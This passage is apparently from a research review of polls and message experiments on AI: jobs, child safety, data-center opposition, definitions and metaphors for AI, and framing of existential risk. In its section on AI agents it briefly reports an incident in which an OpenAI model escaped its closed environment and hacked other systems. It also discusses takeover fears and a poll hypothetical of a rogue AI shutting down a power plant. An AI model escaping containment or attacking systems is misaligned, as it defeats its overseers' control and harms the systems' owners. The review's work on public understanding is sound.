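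Of these explanations, the arithmetic and the sense that AI threatens other people's jobs have the best support. The idea that retraining is a personal duty has the weakest support, because it rests on focus groups and does not fit what Golin and Rauh found.

### Whether the results hold in 2026

The experiments on job messages took place while AI was changing quickly. The Florida study appeared in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and Haslberger and colleagues collected their data in July 2023. Since 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and other large companies have cited AI as a reason for layoffs, so workers who might once have dismissed a forecast can now compare it with news stories.

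Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that American workers saw, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. But 53% of the non-users still felt safe, putting their own chance below 5%.

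Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to it. Workers' fears seem to come partly from using AI. For each extra ten hours a week that people used it, their estimate of their chance of losing their job was 3.2 points higher, even among people in similar occupations. In the 2022 data, Ford found that among people who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, frequent users were more likely than light users to expect a major impact on themselves.

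The British finding about job fears is therefore the one most likely to be out of date. Doing three tasks with the ChatGPT of 2023 did not make people afraid for their jobs, but months of working with a more capable system might. In University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the British study's researchers accept that perceived risk may rise as companies adopt AI more widely. The American surveys don't prove that using AI causes fear, because people who were already nervous may use it more to keep up.

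The results of repeating Menon and Zhang's experiment are harder to predict. A forecast of job losses within two years would probably sound more believable now than it did in March 2024. But people in the control group would also have heard about AI layoffs, so the difference between the groups could shrink even if years of news had made everyone more supportive of protection for workers. The Chinese finding is probably more durable, because it depends on how people handle percentages rather than on what they have heard about AI.

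Polls in 2026 show that the public wants the government to act. A June poll for the progressive group Working Families Power surveyed about 2,500 working-class voters. It found that 73% were worried that AI would cause job losses in the United States and 62% were concerned about effects on themselves or people close to them, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. Another poll, reported by Gizmodo, found that nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in that poll, though it had risen faster than any other over the past year. Neither poll shows whether a campaign message would increase demand for government action.

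Few newer experiments have relevant results. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but mainly to find out why AI has not divided voters more. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered an American experiment in June with 1,500 planned participants and have not posted results. They planned to show people a video about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated topic. They also planned to ask about regulation and redistribution, and to record whether people opted in to training. The training measure would test the idea that workers respond to job threats by looking after themselves.

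Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes a larger follow-up with 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. Participants watch expert predictions about the economy and a simulated encounter with an AI coworker or competitor. Comparing the two should help show whether a broad forecast or a personal experience changes policy views more. A Japanese experiment, *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, may show whether any change lasts, because the researchers plan to ask participants about their policy views again in early 2027.

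## Evidence on messages about children, relationships and local communities

Messages about children came second to messages about jobs in the ranking test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which included none about data centers. Polls show that nearly everyone wants protection for children who use chatbots, and that most Americans now oppose a data center near their home. Much less research tests whether messages about either subject change people's minds.

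### What parents worry about

In Seismic's five-country survey of June 2025, 52% of parents worried about their child becoming friends with an AI, and 69% worried about their child having a romance with one, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. These questions measured worry and did not test a message. The survey took place before the news coverage of Adam Raine's suicide, so parents may be more worried now.

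People seem to mind AI companions more when a child is involved. In the Clearer Thinking survey, adults ranked relationships with AI 15th out of 16 worries. But *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans, found that 63% of registered voters opposed children having AI friends, including 23% who would allow exceptions. Another 30% had no objection as long as the AI did not replace human friends. Toscano and Stone work at the Institute for Family Studies, a family policy group that has campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI.

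They also asked parents what worried them about their children's future. The most common worries were health (51%), crime (50%) and education (47%). Technology's effect on childhood worried 39%, and AI's effect on their children's job prospects worried 38%. The list had no other option about AI, so the answers can't show how many parents feared chatbots. They do show that a message about children can also be about jobs.

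National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,511 parents of public school students, 56% said their child already used chatbots. The group campaigns for stricter rules. Parents' concern extends to learning as well as safety. Hayden (2026) reports that three in four parents with children in school support pausing the introduction of AI into classrooms.

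### Near-unanimous support for protecting children

Large majorities favor protecting children when pollsters ask about policy instead of worry. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, 2,000 adults chose which of two goals Congress should put first. Ninety percent chose guardrails to protect children from harms such as addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide over blocking state laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth." Given a similar choice in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 86% of voters preferred protecting young people online and 7% preferred avoiding regulation for the sake of growth.

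These questions force a lopsided choice, since few people will choose industry growth over preventing children's suicides. The Institute for Family Studies randomized the order of the two answers, which keeps either from benefiting overall from being listed first but doesn't show whether mentioning children changed people's choices. To test that, the institute could have shown half the sample the same choice with "workers" in place of "children." If 85% of that half had chosen guardrails, mentioning children would have raised support by only five points.

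Less emotive questions produce smaller majorities. *'Not Meant for Children'* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey in which just over half of adults wanted chatbots to verify users' ages. Third Way's *Proceed with Caution* found that 83% of voters supported safety standards for chatbots that children use. But when asked who should be mainly responsible for children's safety, 60% of fathers said parents. Mothers were divided, with 44% choosing parents and 48% the government. A warning about chatbots could therefore lead some parents to take away their child's phone instead of calling their representative, much as a warning about jobs could lead workers to retrain.

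Harm to children also has less of an advantage over catastrophe than the ranking test suggests. Toscano and Stone asked voters when AI companies should face major fines. Seventy percent supported fines if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% supported them for bad study help. Voters seem to take a rogue AI as seriously as a dangerous chatbot once they assume the harm has happened. If so, extinction messages may be weak in large part because voters don't believe them.

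### A randomized test with candidates

One experiment in Toscano and Stone's survey comes close to testing a child-safety message. They told each person about a hypothetical candidate for Congress, randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican and as supporting one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. People then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

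Candidates who supported liability for harm to children gained support on balance. Those who backed the other two policies tended to lose support, although reactions varied with party and state. Toscano and Stone call these "genuine causal estimates" but advise readers to treat what people say about switching votes with caution.

Random assignment makes the comparison between candidates fair, but it can't isolate the effect of mentioning children, because the child-safety policy restricts AI companies and the other two policies help them. Voters may prefer candidates who are tough on the industry. A candidate who wanted to make companies liable for harm to workers might have done just as well.

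Published experiments that randomly assign people to read child-safety messages about AI are hard to find, and other experiments on children and AI address different questions. Kim (2025), for example, showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot's reply to an everyday social problem. One was warm and used the first person, and the other made clear that the chatbot was not human. The experiment is useful for designing chatbots, but it doesn't show how parents respond to a warning about them.

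### The rise in opposition to data centers

Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* reports that seven in ten Americans would oppose one near their home, up from four in ten in August 2025. A Gallup poll cited in *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026) put opposition at 71%, higher than opposition to a nuclear plant.

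*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) counts 603 restrictions that local governments placed on data centers between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. Some were in counties where nobody had proposed a data center.

It is less clear that this helps a campaign about AI in general, because people can evidently turn against data centers without becoming more worried about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* found that opposition rose 12 points in four months, to 61%, in a survey of 1,320 adults that ended in July 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to harm the country did not change significantly (39%), and the share who wanted more regulation stayed at 68%.

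An experiment at the University of Virginia suggests otherwise. Researchers randomly assigned people to judge a data center, a warehouse, a landfill or a nuclear plant. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but treated the question about the data center as a judgment of the whole AI industry. The two findings could both be right if dislike of the industry explains why opposition is high and something else, such as electricity prices, explains why it rose. The institute's summary gives no effect sizes, and the institute argues that national security depends on building data centers.

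### The AI Policy Institute's 19-point change

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that conducts polls on advanced AI, tested whether AI rules would make local data centers more acceptable. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute recruited them from opt-in panels, weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The margin of error is 4.2 points.

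Most of the policy questions were forced choices. Three concerned data centers "in your community":

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, or data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban, or data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| No AI-specific rules, or AI guardrails | 6% | 73% | 20% |

Although the wording of the ban did not change, support for it was 19 points lower when the alternative had guardrails. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

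The two questions offered people different proposals, so this isn't a framing effect in the usual sense, although the institute's website describes it as "the same ban, two framings". Suppose a voter prefers a data center with guardrails to no data center, and no data center to one without AI rules. That voter would pick the ban in the first question and the data center in the second without changing their mind.

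The result shows that some opposition is conditional. The institute lists no separate samples for these questions, so the same people probably answered all three. If so, at least 19% of voters preferred a ban to an unregulated data center but did not prefer it to a regulated one. That is a third of those who chose the ban in the first question. A campaign for AI safety rules could try to win over these voters by offering the rules as a condition for building.

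But 38% still chose the ban when guardrails were available, so the website's conclusion that "What voters oppose is data centers without rules" does not hold for them. The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, says that guardrails produce "majority support," although the figure is 47%. It also says that large majorities in both parties would accept a regulated data center, but that result comes from the question that didn't offer a ban.

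The questions also can't show which safeguard mattered to voters. In the full wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), guardrails could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. Some voters may have cared only about the retraining. Under the unregulated option, users of AI would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and its makers would face no new rules. People who chose the ban may have been rejecting that arrangement rather than the building.

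None of the survey's options mentioned electricity bills, water or noise. The survey therefore can't show whether voters would drop their objections about those issues in return for AI rules, or whether rules on bills and water would have persuaded more voters.

A different concession produced a similar change. Climate Power (2026), an environmental campaign group, found that opponents of data centers outnumbered supporters by 16 points if the centers ran on fossil fuels, while supporters led by 25 points if they ran on clean energy, a 41-point shift in net support. In the AI Policy Institute's results, data centers went from 36 points behind the ban to 9 points ahead, a 45-point shift on the same measure. The questions differ, but the similar shifts suggest that people may respond to any condition that makes a project sound more responsible, even one unrelated to AI.

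### An experiment on AI and the environment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered message experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They analyzed answers from 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and that AI's consumption could grow to match that of the Netherlands or Sweden. Each message cited either a scientist or a news article. A control group read no message.

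Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows the difference from the control group:

| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | no significant effect | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
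| Expected use of chatbots in the next six months | no significant effect | −9.3 |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | no significant effect |

The negative message changed beliefs about the environment by 15% of the scale but support for regulation by less than 3%. The negative article in the Science Communication experiment produced a similar pattern. The evidence for the effect on regulation is also fairly weak. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test because they had predicted the effect's direction (P = 0.027). The more common two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

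A message seems to affect policy views more when its subject closely matches the policy. The positive text, about saving energy in buildings, had a large effect on support for subsidizing energy-saving heating and cooling systems. A campaign for limits on data centers should probably describe harm from data centers, not from AI in general.

The fall in expected chatbot use was larger than the rise in support for regulation. Some people may respond to an environmental warning by changing their own habits, which does little to help a campaign for a law. But participants only said they intended to use chatbots less. The negative message had no clear effect on whether people preferred an AI-enabled thermostat, fridge or washing machine, while the positive message made all three more attractive.

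The warning about electricity also made people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity. This is some evidence that worry about one harm can increase worry about another, as it did in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment. Effects on people's expectations of what AI would do to their own lives and work were smaller and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Citing a scientist instead of a news article made almost no difference.

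This experiment is only indirect evidence about community messages, because the text described a country's worth of electricity rather than a neighbor's power bill and did not mention a town, a river or a building.

### Electricity bills, water, noise and local control

Opponents of data centers mostly talk about resources. *The Infrastructure Divide*, an analysis of Reddit posts, grouped 43% of opposing posts under scarce water and electricity. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of 3,200 adults, found that opponents most often used the words "water," "resources" and "environment," while supporters mentioned jobs, community and the future. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town*, 59% said they would consider energy or water prices when deciding whether to support a local project. These studies show which arguments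 people already use, but those arguments may not be the ones that would persuade someone undecided.

Survey results differ on how much electricity prices matter. Heatmap calls rising prices a big part of the reason for the loss of support. But Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a November 2025 poll of 1,000 people in which expected effects on quality of life were twice as important as prices in explaining support. That comparison is hard to interpret because "quality of life" is broad. Someone who dislikes a project for any reason, including its effect on bills, is likely to say that it would make life worse. Opinion has also changed since the poll, when supporters of local data centers outnumbered opponents 40% to 32%.

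Many Americans oppose data centers even when the most common complaints about them are addressed. Third Way's *What's in It for Me* cites a poll about data centers that would use no water and add nothing to customers' electricity costs, in which 43% supported building them in their state and 41% were opposed. The AI Policy Institute found similar opposition, 38%, to data centers with AI guardrails. Perhaps four in ten Americans would oppose a data center on almost any terms, though some respondents may not have believed the promises.

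Supporters of data centers are testing messages too. The Rainey Center read voters eight arguments in favor and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. The most successful argument was that opponents had spread lies, and that new data centers supply their own power and recycle water. The share of voters who said it made them more likely to support construction was 37 points higher than the share who said less likely. Like Noah Wilson's study of extinction texts, this result relies on people's own reports of being persuaded. Still, anyone campaigning on water or bills can expect to hear this reply.

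Experiments on local control are scarce, but Heering and Voeten tested a message about national control in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*. They told some Germans about digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own computing, and this raised support for building data centers only marginally. They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people judge proposals whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. A similar experiment could vary a project's effect on bills, its water use, its noise and whether residents get a vote. The National Security Institute has already compared different kinds of community investment in a randomized experiment, but its findings would help a developer more than a campaigner.

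### How the evidence compares with research on jobs

Jobs messages have the most causal evidence behind them, and it is the least encouraging.

| Theme | What researchers varied at random | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Forecasts, personal risk, wording and use of ChatGPT | Forecasts raised worry but usually not support for policies |
| Communities | Environmental messages, type of facility and reasons to build | Environmental warnings changed beliefs a lot and support for rules a little |
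| Children | A candidate's policy on AI | Voters favored liability for harm to children over policies that help the industry |

The evidence doesn't show that messages about children or communities work better than messages about jobs. Researchers have tested jobs messages more, so they have had more chances to find ones that fail. In a repeat of Menon and Zhang's experiment, warnings about chatbots and children might also raise worry without changing policy views.

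Experiments on child-safety messages might have to measure how important people consider the issue, or whether they act on it, rather than support for rules. When 90% of people already choose guardrails, even a perfect message could add only 10 points. Local messages have more room to change whether people act. In Verasight's survey, 40% said they would sign a petition against a data center in their community, while fewer than one in ten said they would take any action to support one.

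Besides the hundreds of local restrictions on data centers, American states passed 16 of around 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). These totals can't show which messages helped, if any did. A study could compare the messages directly by asking all participants to support the same AI law and randomly varying whether the reason given concerns children, electricity bills or jobs.

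## Experiments on technical definitions, plain language and individual stories

How people respond to a warning about AI depends partly on what they think AI is. Someone who pictures a robot with a mind of its own will respond differently to a demand for safety tests than someone who pictures a spam filter. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to explain social issues, tested explanations of AI on more than 8,000 people. It wanted to build support for action on biased algorithms, not on catastrophic risk.

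FrameWorks Institute (2021) reported on an early stage of the project, a partnership with the MacArthur Foundation that focused on algorithms used to make predictions in policing, child welfare and health care. The institute later published advice for campaigners in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) and the data behind it in *Methods Supplement* (2026).

### Interviews, groups and three surveys

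The researchers began with 50 short interviews in December 2022 to try out seven metaphors, which compared AI to an amplifier, a telescope, steroids, a credit score, a rigged game, the plot of a film and a saw that cuts grooves. They held six online discussion groups of six people each in August 2023, then did another 50 interviews in August 2024 on messages about power and human impact.

They also tested 32 short messages in three survey experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults. In each experiment, a control group read nothing and everyone else read one message. Readers had to keep the message on screen for at least 30 seconds. Everyone then answered questions about bias in AI, misconceptions about AI, possible policies, whether anyone could fix the problem, and how much it mattered.

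The supplement gives conflicting dates. It places the surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, but it also dates the start of testing to December 2022 and places the August 2023 groups before the researchers chose messages for the later surveys. This matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so participants in the first survey may or may not have known about it. Under any of these timelines, the research ended in August 2024.

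### What the definitions did

FrameWorks recommends defining AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data." It advises campaigners to add that AI is not aware or conscious the way humans are.

The researchers chose these wordings after a pilot survey of 250 people, who answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered the questions again. Their understanding improved, and 21% said the definition had changed how they understood AI. But everyone in the pilot read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice.

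The first large survey compared both definitions with a control group, but the supplement gives no effect sizes for them. According to the FrameWorks Institute, a definition alone did not seem enough to make people understand that AI can be biased. Its evidence for the definitions therefore comes mostly from the pilot, the interviews and the discussion groups.

### What the explanations and metaphors did

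The published effect sizes are for four other kinds of message. One explained that AI trained on biased data produces biased results. Another described the people who choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results. A third used an "echo" metaphor to present AI as repeating society's biases, and one version added that AI also repeats the interests of powerful people. The fourth used an "amplify" metaphor to present AI as making society's biases stronger.

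The table shows differences from the control group on a scale from 0 to 100. The supplement's charts label them "percent change," but they are probably points on that scale. FrameWorks counts a result as significant if P is below 0.05 and marginal if it is below 0.10.

| Message | Belief | Difference | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data, two versions | AI is unbiased | −3.0 and −3.2 | See note below |
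| Biased data, two versions | Biased AI, including generative AI, causes harm | +2.8 to +7.2 | See note below |
| Human involvement, two versions | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4 and −6.2 | One significant, one marginal |
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8 | Not significant |
| Echo, with power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5 | Significant |
| Amplify | AI is unbiased | −4.0 | Significant |
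| Amplify | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6 | Marginal |

The two versions of the biased data message produced six results, of which two were significant and two marginal.

These effects are reasonably large, but the groups were small, with about 225 people in each if the surveys divided people equally. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of a difference would be 20 × √(2 / 225) ≈ 1.9 points, and a difference would have to be at least about 3.7 points to be significant. This fits the table, where 4.0 is significant and 3.6 is marginal. Surveys of this size would miss many real effects of the usual size, and the effects that reach significance will tend to be overestimates.

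The number of tests is a bigger concern. With 32 messages and at least five sets of questions, the researchers could make 160 comparisons with the control groups. Even if no message worked, chance alone would make about eight significant. The supplement charts five significant results, all chosen because they support a recommendation, and describes no adjustment for the number of tests. It also charts only one set of results for "amplify," although the surveys tested four versions of that metaphor.

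The plain echo message barely changed beliefs, while the version about power had one of the largest effects in the table. The metaphor alone seems to do little, so a campaign that uses the word "echo" without explaining whose interests AI repeats would probably gain little from it.

People also already have metaphors for AI. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng and Niederhoffer, 2025) collected more than 12,000 of them from Americans over a year and identified 20 common ones. These metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that giving people a new metaphor would change their trust.

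### Justice, rights and support for policy

The second survey included messages about fairness, rights and justice. FrameWorks recommends justice, and reports that in the surveys it helped people see that biased AI harms marginalized communities. The supplement has no effect sizes for any of the three values, so readers can't tell whether justice did better than rights. The justice message also included the claim that AI disproportionately harms "Black, Brown, and low-income communities," and respondents then answered a question about whether biased AI harms people of color, so some of those who agreed may have been repeating what they had just read.

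All three surveys measured support for policies, such as independent audits of the data companies use to train AI, but none of the charted results concerns these policies. Yet FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, lists increased support for regulation as a benefit of talking about power. The published evidence for that benefit comes from interviews in which people who had read about power suggested regulation as a solution. This is a large gap in the evidence, because messages about jobs and the environment often changed beliefs much more than policy views.

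One of FrameWorks' recommended examples also seems to reverse the facts. In the example, health insurers' AI treats low past spending as a sign of high risk, and so denies extra care to Black patients, who have historically spent less. In the best-known real case, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented in 2019, the algorithm treated low spending as a sign of low need, so it rated Black patients as healthier than they were and they missed out on extra care. Critics could easily correct a campaign in public if it used FrameWorks' version.

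### Calming the fear of a takeover

In the interviews and groups, some participants first argued that AI thinks for itself and could "take over." The statement that AI is not conscious seemed to reassure them, and they began to describe AI as a technology people can control. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because it moved the conversation away from what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns" and toward bias.

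A group that campaigns on loss of control would count the same result as a failure, because its audience would lose some of the concern the group hoped to build. The two groups want different things from the same audience, so statistics can't settle which is right. A campaigner who reads that a definition "works" needs to know which belief the researchers were trying to change.

FrameWorks also treats the fear of a takeover as a misconception, but experts disagree about whether it is one. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The recommended definition presents the first camp's view as fact. Of all the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

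Participants who stopped worrying because AI is not conscious drew a conclusion that the definition does not support. Whether people can control an AI system depends on what it can do and how reliably it follows instructions, not on whether it has feelings. A computer virus, for example, has no awareness but can still spread against its author's wishes.

A campaign on bias also probably does not need to calm people about a takeover. FrameWorks assumes that existential fears distract people from bias, but Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this in their experiments on extinction headlines. FrameWorks could have tested its assumption by asking participants about both dangers after they read the definition. Its surveys asked whether AI can develop a consciousness and whether it needs humans, but not whether people might lose control of it.

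Some of the advice would suit both kinds of campaign. For example, explaining that companies choose how to build and use AI shows who is responsible for the outcome, whether that is a biased decision or a dangerous system.

### Whether the definition fits the AI agents of 2026

The definition is still roughly right about how AI systems learn. Developers train them on enormous amounts of data, and the systems pick up patterns from it. But "identifying patterns" leaves out what the systems then do. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, can write and run software, use websites and send messages.

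One tested message, that "humans are required to interpret AI results and put them to use," is now out of date because AI agents put their own results to use. In one incident, an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment where it was running and hacked other systems. People who knew only the FrameWorks definition would struggle to understand how that could happen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the incident as having made catastrophic risk more plausible to focus groups.

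The survey's list of misconceptions is also out of date. It counted people as mistaken if they agreed that AI "does not need human input." People still build AI systems and set them to work, but an agent can now complete a long task without further help, and someone who agrees with the statement today might be thinking of that.

The FrameWorks Institute widened the definition in its August 2026 toolkit, adding that AI uses patterns "to make predictions or support decisions." That covers a program that scores loan applications but leaves the decision to a person. The institute accepts that its definition omits technical detail, as any simple definition must, but the ability to act is too important to omit for an audience that may soon deal with agents at work. A possible replacement is "AI systems are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of data, and some can now carry out tasks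 on their own." Researchers would need to test whether this version is as easy to understand and whether it makes people more or less worried.

### Human-like language

FrameWorks also tells campaigners not to describe AI as if it thinks, decides or has intentions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording matters. Between January and May 2026, Americans recruited through Prolific read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either recommendation systems or the models underlying chatbots. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do," and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them." The analysis covered 815 people, including 97 who instead read unedited articles about AI catastrophe and other severe harms.

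Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. This let them distinguish evidence that wording makes no difference from a lack of evidence that it does. When they combined both technologies, the data favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI. For the language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

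So when a campaigner writes that an AI "decided" to do something, the wording probably doesn't change readers' views much, at least in one sitting. This does not contradict what FrameWorks saw in its groups, because "AI is not conscious" is a claim that people can believe or reject, not just a choice of verb like "the model decides."

The articles about severe harms did make readers less positive about AI's effect on society. Readers also became less confident in safety testing, an unwelcome result for a campaign that wants compulsory safety tests. The data were about 37 times more likely if this confidence had changed than if it had not. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and this comparison had no control group, so the drop may only reflect the change in questions. It was unclear whether the articles increased fear of losing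 control.

### Technical terms and ordinary words

Experiments that replace "superintelligence" or "alignment" with everyday words are very hard to find. Superintelligence ranked low in the Clearer Thinking survey, but the survey defined it for every respondent as AI that outperforms humans "in essentially all domains," and used the word in both the short and long descriptions it tested. The results therefore can't show whether the word itself puts people off. "Alignment," the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is probably even less familiar. Field found that many AI experts did not know specific concepts from AI safety, so a general audience is unlikely to know them either.

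The closest evidence on "existential risk" comes from *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, which reports three pilot studies by the research organization Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, paid part of the cost. The studies measured how much people liked causes and ideas connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

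In one study, about 2,100 Americans saw a set of terms, descriptions of them, or both. People liked most of the terms less without a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. They seem to have been unsure what the terms meant rather than hostile to them. Without a description, "global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular and "existential security" was not. The word "existential" may be part of the reason, but the two phrases also differ in other ways. "Longtermism," the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, ranked last with or without a description.

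Another study compared two descriptions of work on AI risk, each shown to about 700 Americans. One described the work as making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the other as preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. Across all the causes tested, the more controversial descriptions were generally less popular. But people liked work on pandemics just as much when the description mentioned "the destruction of humanity." Rethink Priorities suggests that Covid-19 had made such language sound less alarmist. If so, talk of extinction from AI might become more acceptable after a serious accident.

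In the third study, 1,200 British adults read names with descriptions. "AI safety" averaged 6.00 on a seven-point scale and "global catastrophic risk reduction" averaged 5.95. A random person would be expected to rate "AI safety" higher only about 51% of the time, so a campaign could use either phrase without losing popularity. But all three studies measured how much people liked the wording, so they can't show which words would persuade anyone to support a law.

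Familiar words can also mislead. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports an older American experiment in which people were asked whether products such as smart speakers use "AI," "automation," "machine learning" or "robotics," and their answers differed depending on which term the question used. A campaign that replaces "AI" with "automation" to sound plainer may make its audience think of factory machines.

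Guessing which words people prefer is hard. Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six of its comparisons, and traders picked the wrong winner in four. For example, they expected British people to like "effective altruism" more than "global catastrophic risk reduction."

### One victim or many

Psychologists have long found that people respond more strongly to one person in need than to large numbers of victims, a pattern called the identifiable victim effect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward for an honours thesis, that looked for the same effect in warnings about AI. The researchers recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia through Prolific. Each person read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons, which either described harm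 to a particular person or gave statistics about the scale of the problem.

Concern rose after every story, and it ended up 0.06 points higher among people who had read about one victim (P = 0.016). If the scale ran from 1 to 5, that difference would be 1.5% of the range. The effect is probably real but small, so adding a named victim probably won't make a weak message effective.

The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through how vivid the story seemed and how much through how controllable the risk seemed. Vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.06), and perceived control for almost none. The remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that vividness fully explained the effect.

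"Fully" is too strong because, with a standard error of 0.03, the remaining effect could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.08, a range that includes the size of the whole effect. The researchers also did not assign vividness at random, so people who were already more worried may have found the stories more vivid, which would produce the same pattern. In a caption in the post, the stories about individuals are rated as less vivid, the reverse of the analysis, though this looks like a slip.

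Human extinction has no identifiable victim because it hasn't happened, so a campaign about it can offer only a forecast about everyone alive or a story about a person readers know is invented. A campaign against harmful chatbots, by contrast, can tell the story of a real teenager, with a name, a photograph and grieving parents.

A story can be compelling even when its victim is invented. The most compelling story in the experiment was about one person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future. But people know what poison gas does, and the danger came from humans misusing AI. A reader of the same post doubted that the finding would apply to an AI takeover, because specific takeover scenarios seem to backfire by giving skeptics more details to disbelieve. The experiment included no takeover story, so it can't show whether the reader is right.

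### Stories about the reader's own life

Stories may help people imagine harms they would not otherwise think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people who had read no story mostly named damage to health, loss of services and invasion of privacy. Those who read stories named a wider range of harms, and those who also discussed the stories named the widest range. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is higher when answers are spread over more categories. The scores correspond to about five equally common harms without a story, eight with a story and 13 with a story and discussion. Thinking of more harms does not necessarily make people more worried, but it could help a campaign whose audience can picture only one kind of danger.

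A story can also put the reader in the victim's place. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which people answer questions about their circumstances and then write, with an AI's help, about how an event would affect their own lives. They tested it on two subjects unrelated to AI risk. In the first experiment, some of the 1,007 American participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, some of the 894 participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Others read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something irrelevant.

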